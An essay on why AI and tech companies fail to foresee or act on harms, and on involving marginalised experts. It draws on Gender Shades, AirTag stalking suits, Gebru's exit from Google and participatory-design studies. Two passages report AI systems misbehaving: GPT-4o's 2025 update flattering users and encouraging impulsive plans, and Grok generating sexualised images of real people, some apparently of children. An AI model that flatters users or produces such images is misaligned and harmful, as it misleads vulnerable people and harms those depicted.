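The researchers did not measure whether the more diverse teams produced less biased systems. All 25 people worked for the same company, and 20 of them were White. Nobody described conflict or awkwardness in a diverse team, although other studies of software teams have found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the interviews were not anonymous and asked about diversity in connection with reducing bias, which almost everyone approves of. Participants would probably have been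 reluctant to say that diversity had made no difference.

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) reports on the same 25 people as the first paper, from four AI projects in one company, so it is not independent support. The projects, interview dates and table of participants' characteristics match, and several remarks appear in both papers in slightly different translations.

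The two papers also differ on how long the interviews lasted. The first reports interviews of 23 to 42 minutes and 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings in total. The second reports interviews of 17 to 35 minutes and a total of about six hours. Three of the 25 people answered in writing, but the other 22 interviews would total more than eight hours even if each lasted only 23 minutes, so the first paper's figures can't all be right.

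For the second paper, the researchers also read discussions in two of the company's internal chat groups and examined test documents from one project. The paper adds the concept of a *bias smell*, a warning sign that a project may be hiding a bias. The term is modelled on "code smells", the signs of poorly designed code that programmers learn to look for. The researchers list six bias smells. Two are having a team whose members share similar backgrounds and experience, and failing to consider how users differ. The other four are technical: oversimplifying the setting in which people will use the system, unbalanced data, unsuitable measures of success and unsystematic testing.

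One participant explained how a model can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about every member of one group. This can happen when the group makes up a tenth of the data and the model is right about everyone else. An engineer of any background can find this mistake by calculating accuracy for each group separately, but only if someone has thought of the group and recorded who belongs to it.

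## Case histories of harms missed and warnings overruled

In 2017 IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii were all selling software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Each product was correct for roughly nine faces in ten. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured accuracy separately by gender and skin tone, and found that most of the mistakes were on photographs of women with darker skin.

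### A test that nobody had run

Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist then at MIT, had become interested in the subject because a face-detection program often could not find her face unless she put on a white mask. The standard photo collections were badly suited to checking for a wider problem, because about 80% of the faces in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. She and Gebru therefore gathered 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin shade. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

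| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

This was most likely the first point of failure, in which nobody imagines the harm. That inference rests on how fast the companies improved once they knew, and no internal documents support it. The retest also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and their products were wrong about 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Amazon disputed the result, partly because the researchers had not used its newest version. The companies named in the first study had largely or partly fixed the problem by then, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates about as high as those companies had at the start.

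The person who noticed the problem was someone the software failed, as the difference claim would predict. But the three companies improved in little more than a year, too short a time for their workforces to have changed much. They seem to have lacked a test rather than an ability, which is evidence against the limit claim for any harm that a company can count. IBM left the general face-recognition business in 2020. Microsoft withdrew its gender-guessing feature in 2022, so its 1.5% figure from 2018 cannot be updated.

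### A danger that Apple foresaw in outline

Apple's AirTag, a $29, coin-sized tracker for keys and bags, is the nearest real equivalent of the messaging app's location feature. Nearby Apple devices pick up its Bluetooth signal and pass its position to the owner, so it works almost anywhere people live. Someone who hides one in another person's car can follow the car.

Apple clearly anticipated that people could use AirTags to track others without their knowledge. When it released the AirTag in April 2021, an iPhone would alert its user to an unknown AirTag moving with them, and the tag would make a sound if it moved while away from its owner. When asking a court to dismiss a lawsuit, Apple (2023) called these safeguards the first of their kind in the industry.

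Critics objected almost at once. In May 2021 Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that Apple would have made the same choices if it had consulted "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse" (Fortune, 2022). Later that year Apple released an app that let Android users scan for AirTags. In *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022), Apple wrote that it had taken the problem seriously in the design, and promised earlier alerts, louder sounds and help in finding a hidden tag. Google did not announce automatic alerts for Android phones until July 2023, so for more than two years Android users had to suspect a tag before they could search for one.

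The first lawsuit over stalking with AirTags came in December 2022, and 38 people eventually joined it. Federal judge Vince Chhabria let three of them go ahead with claims of negligence and product liability, though he thought it a close question (Chhabria, 2024, *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss*). He wrote that the AirTag's usefulness to stalkers had been "obvious" from the beginning. In March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class (Atkins, 2026, *Apple AirTag Plaintiffs Can't Get Class Cert. In Tracking Suit*).

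Many then sued separately. Top Class Actions (2026) counted at least 16 new suits, and MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) counted more than 30. More followed in the summer and autumn, including one by two women in Detroit who say former partners tracked them.

The new suits quote Apple documents from the first case. In one, the company accepts that its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". This isn't very damaging, because no safeguard could make a tracker useless to every stalker. In a more interesting one, according to MacRumors, Apple conceded that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its policy on unwanted tracking before it released the product. If the quotation is fair, Apple came to agree with Galperin. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations, and this one seems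 to date from after the launch, so it doesn't establish what anyone at Apple knew beforehand.

Consulting such organisations might have helped, because the safeguards work better against some stalkers than others. The tag makes a sound only after a period away from its owner, eight to 24 hours according to the plaintiffs. A man who hides a tag in his wife's car and comes home to her every night may never be away from it for that long. The plaintiffs also allege that removing the battery alerts the owner, so a woman who disables the tag this way would reveal that she has found it. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) concerns alerts that someone turned off with the iPhone's passcode, which a partner is far more likely to know than a stranger.

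One plaintiff, John Kirkman, had tried to keep his new address from his estranged wife. She turned up there one weekend in 2022 and banged on the door. The next day, his iPad showed an alert about an unknown AirTag. His daughter had already received such an alert in his car but had not mentioned it because she did not know what it meant. He took several days to find the tag, which was taped inside his rear bumper.

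The AirTag therefore fits the second point of failure best. Apple knew that people would use it for stalking but seems not to have understood well enough how partners and former partners stalk. This explains only the launch. Over the next three years, according to the suits, Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking. By then it knew the dangers and was choosing how much to change the product and how quickly.

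Apple has a reasonable defence. It points out that the plaintiffs in the first suit discovered the tag because of its safeguards in nearly every incident. It also denies having called the AirTag "stalker-proof", a phrase it attributes to reporters. But people who never found a tag would not know to sue, so most plaintiffs are bound to be people whom the safeguards alerted. One exception is a woman in Oregon who sued in September 2026 and says she never received a warning.

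None of these documents describes the people who designed the AirTag, so they provide no evidence linking its faults to anyone's social position. Kirkman's case also fits the pattern only loosely, since he is a man and his alleged stalker is a woman. Apple seems to have lacked knowledge of partner abuse, and most men and most women at the company may have lacked it too.

### When testers felt that something was off

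In a chatbot, *sycophancy* is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched a model update. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were working on related problems, but none of the tests that a new version had to pass measured sycophancy. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. These ratings probably made the model more flattering, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The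 automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers disagreed, saying that the model "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the favourable numbers outweighed their unease. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something had gone wrong, and the next day the company began restoring the old version. It has since said that the launch was "the wrong call".

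This case is closest to the third point of failure, because OpenAI heard the testers but gave their judgement too little weight. It also partly fits the second, since the testers had not worked out what was bothering them.

Social position seems to explain little here. The testers were experienced designers of OpenAI's models, employed to make this kind of judgement, and the flattery could affect anyone who used the product. OpenAI doesn't give the testers' gender or race, and people in a mental-health crisis were presumably in more danger than others, so position may have played some part. But a preference for numbers over impressions is enough to explain the decision.

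The virtual-reality team in Widder's interviews may have dismissed the complaint about white hands because a woman of colour made it. But OpenAI treated its own experts in much the same way, so a team can do this without any prejudice against the speaker. Critics should therefore be more careful about cases in which the person who objects is marginalised.

It is also hard to say how unreasonable OpenAI was at the time. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May. Testers' unease was weak evidence if they had felt it about all five and four had turned out fine, but if they had objected only to this one, the company should have stopped. OpenAI does not say whether testers had objected to the earlier updates, but it now promises to block a launch based on such impressions even when the quantitative results look good.

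### Two accounts of Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team in 2020. That autumn she and several colleagues finished a paper on large language models, the systems that now run chatbots. They argued that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from the text they are trained on, and mislead readers into thinking that the models understand text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

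Google and Gebru give different accounts of what happened next. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had sent the paper for review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone who had commented on the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says she had offered to discuss a leaving date but had not resigned, and that Google fired her in early December while she was on holiday. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues the company's diversity efforts were pointless. The paper came out the following March.

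Google's own employees had described these harms in writing, so the company did not fail to imagine them. If Dean's account is right, the reviewers doubted the paper's quality, and rejecting a weak paper is not a failure. If they doubted it because a Black woman known for criticising the company had written it, this was testimonial injustice. If they believed it but did not want Google's name on it because the company was investing heavily in these models, this was the fourth point of failure.

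Google could have settled part of this dispute with its routine records of when papers were submitted and whether they were approved. If reviewers regularly approved papers that arrived a day before the deadline, lateness was not the real reason for blocking this one.

### Grok's images and the warnings before them

The clearest example of the fourth point of failure concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, for which the *Washington Post* journalists Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network.

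In spring 2025, a person who worked with Grok's image generator began to see many requests to "undress" people in photographs, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about such a request drew more than 27 million views. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of the year, xAI's safety team had only two or three people. In early December, three senior staff responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving.

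That month, xAI built the image-editing tool into X, where anyone with an account could use it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or about three a second. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

On 9 January 2026 the company limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which critics called "insulting" (Nolan, 2026). Five days later it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). In a later check by Reuters, Grok still produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

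Musk said he was not aware of Grok making any naked images of minors, and that Grok refuses illegal requests apart from occasional "adversarial hacking". He and xAI did not answer the *Post*'s questions. Most of its sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. X's safety teams also said they had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI, so some of the engineers may never have heard the warnings. Even so, it is hard to believe that nobody in charge knew, because the requests were public and one had reached millions of people six months earlier.

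A more diverse team might not have changed much. Reuters tried the same or very similar prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. The companies behind them hire from much the same, mostly male, pool of engineers as xAI, so the make-up of their staff can hardly explain the difference, and the companies' priorities explain it better. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk was pressing xAI's staff to make Grok more popular, and kept promoting a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. Perhaps he and his managers would have worried more about a harm that fell mainly on men. But that would be a failure to care about the women in the pictures, and people had already warned him, so another warning from a woman might not have helped.

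OpenAI's council on well-being, a group of eight researchers and other experts, unanimously warned the company about its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. They said that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way in. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the warning, as cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and also reported that OpenAI's age checks had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives a figure of roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would let in about 12 million of them.

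OpenAI kept developing adult mode after the warning. By March 2026 it had postponed the launch indefinitely, though it said the feature was still coming. The council may have persuaded it to delay, or the faulty age checks may have been reason enough. The public learned of the dispute only because someone told a newspaper.

### What is missing from a collection of failures

People who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. Chhabria called the AirTag's danger obvious three years after the launch, in a case with 38 plaintiffs. At an earlier hearing, according to The Record, he had repeated their allegation that people were "screaming from the rooftops" when Apple announced it. A dated warning is the best protection against hindsight. Galperin's is from the month after the launch. The new suits allege that domestic-violence advocates warned Apple before the launch,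 and a copy of one of their letters would be better evidence that the harm was foreseeable than any later opinions.

Even a warning dated before the harm can mislead if nobody counts the other warnings. Suppose staff raise 40 concerns about a new product and two come true. A reporter who investigates afterwards will find those two, and the people who raised them will seem to have foreseen the harm and been ignored. But the managers had 40 concerns and no way of knowing which two to act on.

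The cases here became public through an academic test, a lawsuit, a company's apology, a public quarrel and leaks to newspapers. They therefore exclude harms that nobody measured, sued over or leaked, and most harms that a team noticed in time. If eight out of ten teams were mostly male, we would expect about eight out of ten scandals to come from mostly male teams even if a team's makeup made no difference.

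### Telling "did not see" from "saw and shipped"

For a single product, the right records could often settle which kind of failure occurred.

| Point of failure | What the records from before the launch would contain |
|---|---|
| Not imagined | The list of risks and the test plan omit the danger, and no message mentions it |
| Not understood | Somebody raised it, and the reply or the fix deals with a different problem |
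| Not believed | Somebody raised it, and the reply disputes the evidence |
| Not acted on | The reply accepts the danger and gives another reason to launch, such as a date or a growth target |

OpenAI's account of the sycophancy update is unusually useful because it covers most of this, although the company wrote it and chose what to include. In the AirTag case, Judge Chhabria could not tell from the complaint which safeguards had existed at which times, and he noted that the plaintiffs would need a clearer timeline to establish when, if ever, Apple had been careless.

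Records can also be incomplete in a way that favours the company. Managers who expect a lawsuit may prefer to discuss a danger in person, so an empty file could mean either that nobody thought of the danger or that everybody did and chose not to write it down. A manager who deliberately avoided asking, like the one in the messaging-app case whose year depends on the location feature, would leave the same empty file as one who never thought to ask.

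To find out whether social position made the difference, a researcher would need a log of every concern that staff raised across many launches, including who raised it, what the company did, and whether the harm happened. None of these cases provides one. With such a log, the researcher could check whether women's warnings about stalking, for instance, came true more often than men's, and whether managers were more likely to dismiss women's correct warnings than men's. A company could start keeping this log now, but its lawyers might well advise against it because a court could use it to establish what the company had known.

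## What centring marginalised experts means and how companies do it

Critics who think that a team's social position blinded it to a harm usually propose *centring marginalised experts*. This means giving people who know a marginalised group's situation, from experience or study, a leading part in finding and judging harms. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *“Data Feminism” Presents an Intersectional Feminist Way to Think About Data Science*, call this blindness the *privilege hazard*. According to *Come to us first* (2024), a study of community organisations in AI partnerships, it arises when people with technical skills do a disproportionate share of the data work, others defer to them as the experts, and other viewpoints drop out without anyone intending it.

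D'Ignazio and Klein illustrate the hazard with *Gender Shades*, writing that no coder, tester or user of the face software had found the problem "or even thought to look". They can't know this about the users, since someone whose face a camera kept failing to detect may have told nobody. But it is probably true of the companies, which seem never to have tested for the problem.

Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, adopts the idea and argues for starting with the people whom AI systems affect most. People at the margins of society are harmed most when these systems fail, while the large companies and elite universities that create the systems get most of the benefit. This gives companies a moral reason to involve marginalised people, in addition to the reason that they have useful knowledge. Even if the messaging-app team already knew everything a woman in hiding could tell them, she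 might still have a right to a say in whether the app shows her neighbourhood. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call a reason for involving people *instrumentalist* if the aim is better results and *normative* if the aim is to do right by those people. A company that has both reasons may need to involve different people for each. For example, a refuge worker who has never been stalked may know more about stalking than most people who have been, but she has less of a claim to a say on her own behalf.

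*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) builds on Fricker's work. After Flint, Michigan began taking its water from a polluted river, residents complained that it was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them, and the crisis gained national attention only when academics found alarming levels of lead. Kay and colleagues think AI developers can dismiss people in a similar way. By working with the people their systems affect, developers could learn concepts they lack and find out which of their own prejudices stop them from listening.

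But Kay and colleagues doubt that this would work against wilful hermeneutical ignorance, where people have encountered the concepts but refuse to use them. They conclude that epistemic justice needs more radical change and suggest, among other things, that underrepresented groups should own and control data about themselves.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the argument from knowledge as a list of premises, but it seems to go like this:

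1. Some of the harms a product does are easier to notice for people who know the situation of those it harms.
2. Few of the people who build the product know that situation.
3. The builders will therefore miss some of these harms, often without realising it.
4. Other people know the situation well enough to spot them.
5. If a company gives those people a leading part in the work, it will act on what they know.
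6. A company that wants to avoid these harms should therefore give them a leading part.

In its modest form, step 4 is the claim that people know a good deal about what has happened to them or what they have worked on for years, which is hard to deny. A few clear cases are enough to support step 3, because it is only the claim that builders will miss "some" harms.

Step 5 is the weakest. OpenAI had expert testers and overruled them, and xAI's managers received repeated warnings. Whether a company acts on what people know depends on when it asks them, what it shows them and whether they can stop anything. "Centring" can describe almost any arrangement, from a 30-minute rating task to a board seat, and these arrangements address failures at different steps.

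### From rating to control

Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about public planning, ranked forms of citizen participation as rungs on a ladder, from "manipulation" at the bottom to "citizen control" at the top. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version for data and AI, in which an organisation can inform people, consult them, involve them, collaborate with them or empower them to decide. Delgado and colleagues describe four levels, with participants "owning" the project at the highest.

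The table applies the same idea to the forms a technology company might use. It shows a typical arrangement for each, but real arrangements vary.

| Form | Who chooses the people | When they enter | What they see | What they can change | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating panel | The company or a contractor | Once there are outputs to judge | Single outputs and a list of harms | The score of an output | A fee per task |
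| Paid consultation | The project's leader | Usually once, often at the prototype stage | A prototype or a set of questions | Mostly the interface | A fee per session |
| Standing advisory group | Company staff | When a team asks for advice | The product's background and known failures | Nothing directly, since they only advise | A fee for their time |
| Hiring into the team | Managers | From the first planning meeting | Most of what colleagues see | Whatever their job allows | A salary |
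| Shared or community control | The community, at least in part | Before anyone decides to build | Whatever the agreement entitles them to | Whether the project goes ahead | Sometimes a share in the data or the product |

A rating panel can help when a team doesn't believe a complaint. A product manager can blame one colleague's objection on temperament, but would find it harder to explain away the 61 raters out of 104 who marked the chatbot's lynching reply unsafe that way. Panels are also cheap, since the DIVE raters' pay came to about $36 an hour. But they do little when a team fails to imagine a harm, because somebody at the company has already written the list of harms.

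People who are consulted can raise things that nobody asked about. A refuge worker who spent an hour with the messaging-app team before they had designed anything could have told them that a contact may be a threat, and why an "off" switch would not be enough. That would have addressed both a failure to imagine the harm and a failure to understand it. If the team had called her a week before the launch, they would more likely have asked her whether the switch was easy to find.

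A standing group meets with the same company repeatedly, so its members can learn how the products work and ask what happened to their last advice. Staff also have time to find out whose warnings tend to be right, which should make them less likely to disbelieve the group.

A team member has the best chance of objecting early, because she hears about the location feature before anyone would think of asking an outsider. But unlike a refuge worker, she depends on the team and its managers. The engineer who complained about the white virtual hands was a team member, and she decided not to press too hard.

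Only shared control directly addresses the fourth point of failure, because the people who know of the danger can refuse to let the feature launch. Delgado and colleagues mention groups of African language researchers and of queer AI researchers who design and evaluate systems for their own communities. Groves and colleagues list *data trusts*, institutions through which people jointly govern data, and governance boards led by citizens. However, a board with the power to refuse a feature may not recognise its danger. A board of ordinary users with no experience of stalking could approve the location feature unanimously.

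Control also takes time that people may not have. In one project that Delgado and colleagues describe, participants were meant to help decide where resources should go, but nobody could vote 100 times a day. The researchers therefore chose some participants to train models that made the decisions on their behalf. This lets a person's general preferences count in every decision, but a model trained on past preferences is unlikely to account for a new danger.

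### Choosing people for what they know

Unless a community has some control, the company decides whom to ask. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, think AI projects often choose badly. They say projects justify including marginalised people by appealing to standpoint theory, which holds that people have to work to gain a standpoint, but then assume that anyone with the right demographic label has one.

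Fazelpour and Fleisher use hate speech rating as their example. Suppose that one of five raters recognises a coded slur because she has spent years discussing such language with other people it targets. The panel decides by majority, so she is outvoted four to one. The company notices that she is the only member of her group on the panel and adds two more, but neither has come across the slur, and she is outvoted six to one. The panel now looks more inclusive but makes the same mistake, and the company has less reason to suspect it.

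They recommend partnering with community leaders, advocacy groups and other civil society organisations, because people who have worked on a problem together are more likely to have the relevant standpoint. They also recommend that raters give reasons for their verdicts and see one another's reasons. If the woman can explain the slur, she may persuade the other six, and the company can check whether her explanation is right.

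Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a rule about inquiry ("zetetic" comes from a Greek word for inquiring). An investigator who wants to know whether a remark was a microaggression, and who knows only which group each possible informant belongs to, should ask members of the oppressed group. On average, they have more experience of such remarks, better incentives to point them out and more contact with others who have suffered them. But group membership is only a rough guide to these things. If the investigator learns that one member of a racial minority has suffered discrimination and another has avoided it, the investigator should rely mostly on that information instead of on group membership.

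The invented figures from the start of this account, in which 15% of women and 5% of men have had a stalker, illustrate how much this can matter. In this example, someone who has had a stalker has an assumed 80% chance of spotting the danger in the location feature, and anyone else has a 20% chance.

| What the company knows about the reviewer | Chance that the reviewer spots the danger |
|---|---|
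| He is a man | 23% |
| She is a woman | 29% |
| The reviewer has had a stalker | 80% |

Choosing a woman instead of a man raises the chance of spotting the danger by six percentage points, while choosing someone of either gender who has had a stalker raises it by more than 50. The size of this gap depends on the assumed numbers, but choosing by experience will do better than choosing by a label such as gender whenever experience is what helps people spot the danger and the label predicts that experience poorly.

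Even if the Cardiff argument is right, group membership may still indicate things that the investigator can't observe, such as whom a person talks to. The argument also doesn't justify complete deference to anyone. Applying it is difficult in practice, because a decent employer won't ask its staff which of them have been stalked. A company can instead ask a refuge to suggest people who are willing to talk about being stalked, or hire one of the refuge's workers for a few days.

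The number of such people a panel needs depends on the panel's purpose. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three meanings of "diverse" that companies easily mix up. On the figures above, if the app has equal numbers of women and men, 10% of its users have had a stalker. A panel of 20 is diverse in the *representative* sense if it matches the users, so two members would have had a stalker. In the *egalitarian* sense, ten would have had one and ten would not. In the *normic* sense, a panel is more diverse the further it departs from the people who usually dominate, so all 20 might have had one.

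A representative panel is right for finding out whether users like the feature, but a panel close to the normic kind would be better for finding out how it could hurt someone. That panel might also include an engineer or two to explain what the app actually sends.

### What participation usually amounts to

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers about AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose the participants. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects found people through an established relationship with a community.

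All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, and only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose. Of the 68 projects that used surveys, interviews and similar methods to learn people's preferences, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but thought this was still better than nothing.

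No project that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let its participants decide against using AI. However, their search was for papers describing the design of an AI system, so it would probably have missed any project whose participants talked the team out of building one.

Many of these projects came from universities. The most recent evidence on companies is from Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first read 56 guidance documents to see why 29 organisations, including governments, United Nations bodies and campaign groups, recommend involving people. Of these organisations, 26 hoped it would shift some power over decisions to the people affected, and 22 hoped it would help developers anticipate risks.

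Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one particular system. The most common motive for involving people, chosen by 58% of respondents, was to understand their needs. Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people the system affects.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affects it | Respondents who had involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
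| The general public | 28% | 4% |

A company that tests a product only with customers will miss the people who are affected by it but don't use it. For example, someone who finds an AirTag taped inside their bumper did not buy it, and Apple could have run many sessions with people who lose their keys without meeting anyone in that position.

Kallina and colleagues also report that respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, at least for the public, because 4% of 130 is only about five people. The sample is also limited because most respondents came from an online recruitment service that could not select AI workers directly, so the researchers relied on what people said about their own jobs.

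The ten interviews that followed help to explain the figures. Eight interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, once there was something to show. None had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect, and nearly all said that management or a client set it. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that managers cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation. Asking more people would not have prevented this, which is an example of the fourth point of failure.

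Groves and colleagues found much the same in 12 interviews held earlier, between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine were with people at commercial AI labs. Participation gave outsiders no decision-making power. Interviewees mentioned consultation most often, generally with subject specialists rather than members of the public. One interviewee had to "go back and get a different answer" when participants gave an unwelcome one. The same person described how a company can use a conversation as cover: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

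Most interviewees had agreed to be interviewed because they already knew about participation, but most still couldn't say much about what their own company did. Participation is therefore probably rarer in the industry than the interviews suggest, though some labs may do more than their staff knew or wished to discuss.

Interviewees also said that even a well-meaning team can't easily tell whom a general-purpose model will affect, or how. A team building a location feature at least knows that it should talk to people who are afraid of being found. One company gathered members of the public to discuss the possible harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and had no useful effect that the company could see.

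### Google's roundtable

Google has run one of the better-documented advisory groups since 2019. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023) describe its first four years in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*. They draw on the philosophy behind this debate, quoting Medina on how privileged people might gain some meta-lucidity. They say the members' lives and training give them a lucidity about equity that the company lacks.

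The original members included professors of law and education, the director of a charity, and research directors at policy organisations. Google's staff looked for people who worked on fairness, were skilled at analysing evidence and together covered many fields. None of these criteria is demographic, so the selection comes fairly close to what Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend. These criteria also make members more likely to be people who study evictions than people facing one. The fields on the first list include education, health, disability and criminal justice, but not domestic abuse, so a group like this could discuss the location feature and still miss the danger.

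Product teams bring their questions to the Google researchers who organise the roundtable, and these researchers help them prepare a presentation. The team explains the product's background, shows real examples of how it works and admits the failures it has already found, so the members see more than participants in an ordinary user test would. Google pays the members for their time, though Smith-Loud and colleagues do not say how much. The roundtable has no veto and no formal place in the company's process for approving AI products, but that process refers some teams to it.

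A team that consults experts only when it has a question must first suspect that something might be wrong. The messaging-app team would have had no question to ask. Referrals can bring in some teams like this. Smith-Loud and colleagues say the discussion would ideally happen while a team is still deciding which problem to solve.

The most persuasive example in their paper concerns teams that wanted to check whether products worked equally well for different groups of users. The teams had to estimate which group each user belonged to, and they asked the roundtable to approve their methods. The members replied that the deeper problem was whether people could trust a large technology company with such data at all, given how others had misused it. The teams had thought about the accuracy of the estimates, but better accuracy would not remove the harm the members raised. This is roughly what we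 would expect if the argument for centring marginalised experts is right, although a privacy lawyer from any background might have said the same.

### Whether any product changed

Smith-Loud and colleagues list things that teams may do after a session, such as adding to a dataset, dropping a risky use or giving users more control. They don't name a product that changed or compare one before and after a session. They organised the roundtable or were members of it, so their favourable view of it is unsurprising. Google could have learned more with little extra work by having each team list the dangers it foresaw, once before the session and once after, and then comparing both lists with later complaints.

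Companies may also have unpublished results. Groves and colleagues heard that labs see their methods as commercial secrets and worry about publicity. A lab that reported changing a feature on a refuge worker's advice would also have to admit the harm the feature might have caused.

The clearest changes came from people outside the companies. After *Gender Shades*, all three companies it tested improved their face software. Birhane's thesis includes an audit of the offensive categories in Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures for training AI systems. The audit led to the withdrawal of the whole collection. In both cases the researchers chose their own question and published the answer, so nobody at the organisations responsible could tell them to find a different answer.

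## Where centring marginalised experts falls short

Some of the sharpest critics of centring marginalised experts share its aims. They accept that the people a product harms often know things its makers don't, but they doubt that inviting those people to meetings, paying them or letting them make the final decision will get that knowledge into the product.

### Who reaches the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recounts a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered him the story and her notes. Táíwò is a Black philosophy professor, but neither of them had lived in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had entered the United States under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers, which helped him get into advanced classes at school and then into university.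 He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

Táíwò sees Helen's offer as part of a habit of *deference*, which means adopting someone's judgement because of who they are instead of weighing the reasons oneself. Most people who get into newsrooms, conference rooms and other places with influence already have some advantages, so the members of a marginalised group who get in tend to differ from those who suffer most. Deferring to these members gives the group's most advantaged people control of its agenda and resources, which Táíwò calls *elite capture*.

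Suppose the messaging company asks its staff whether they know anyone who has had a stalker, and a designer suggests a friend who is a lawyer. When a former colleague began following the friend, she moved house and bought a second phone. She tells the team that a clear "off" switch would have been enough for her. She is probably right, and the team feels more confident after hearing from her, but a woman whose former partner still pays her phone bill may not be able to use the switch safely.

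Pearlman and Williams sensibly reply in *Why You Ought to Defer* that people should believe a well-paid Black colleague about racism in powerful institutions, but should not treat her experience as typical of all Black people and should seek out others. Selecting people with social advantages can also help. Brancazio and Levy point out in *Do We Still Need Experts?* that early feminist writers such as Christine de Pizan came from relatively privileged families, and that education and time to think probably helped them see what was wrong with the ideas of their day. The lawyer, for example, may know a great deal about getting a court order even if she knows little about sharing a phone account.

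Táíwò grants that deferring may be the best anyone can do while the room stays as it is, but he would rather build different rooms. His example is Flint. The state's environmental department had fifty trained scientists, but its report left out two contaminated water samples. The emergency manager who led the switch to river water was African American, like many residents, but this shared identity didn't protect them. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and showed that the official report was wrong. Years of further campaigning led to a $600 million settlement and the replacement of pipes.

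An equivalent for the messaging app might be a laboratory run by refuges that tests apps for dangers to their residents and publishes the results. The company would not choose the laboratory's staff or questions. Setting one up is a much bigger undertaking than inviting a speaker, and a junior designer can't do it before the next launch. The Raven's *Power to the People*, a review of Táíwò's book *Elite Capture*, argues that his political philosophy should give individuals a greater role. Táíwò's own answer to Helen was on a smaller scale. He suggested that they write something together.

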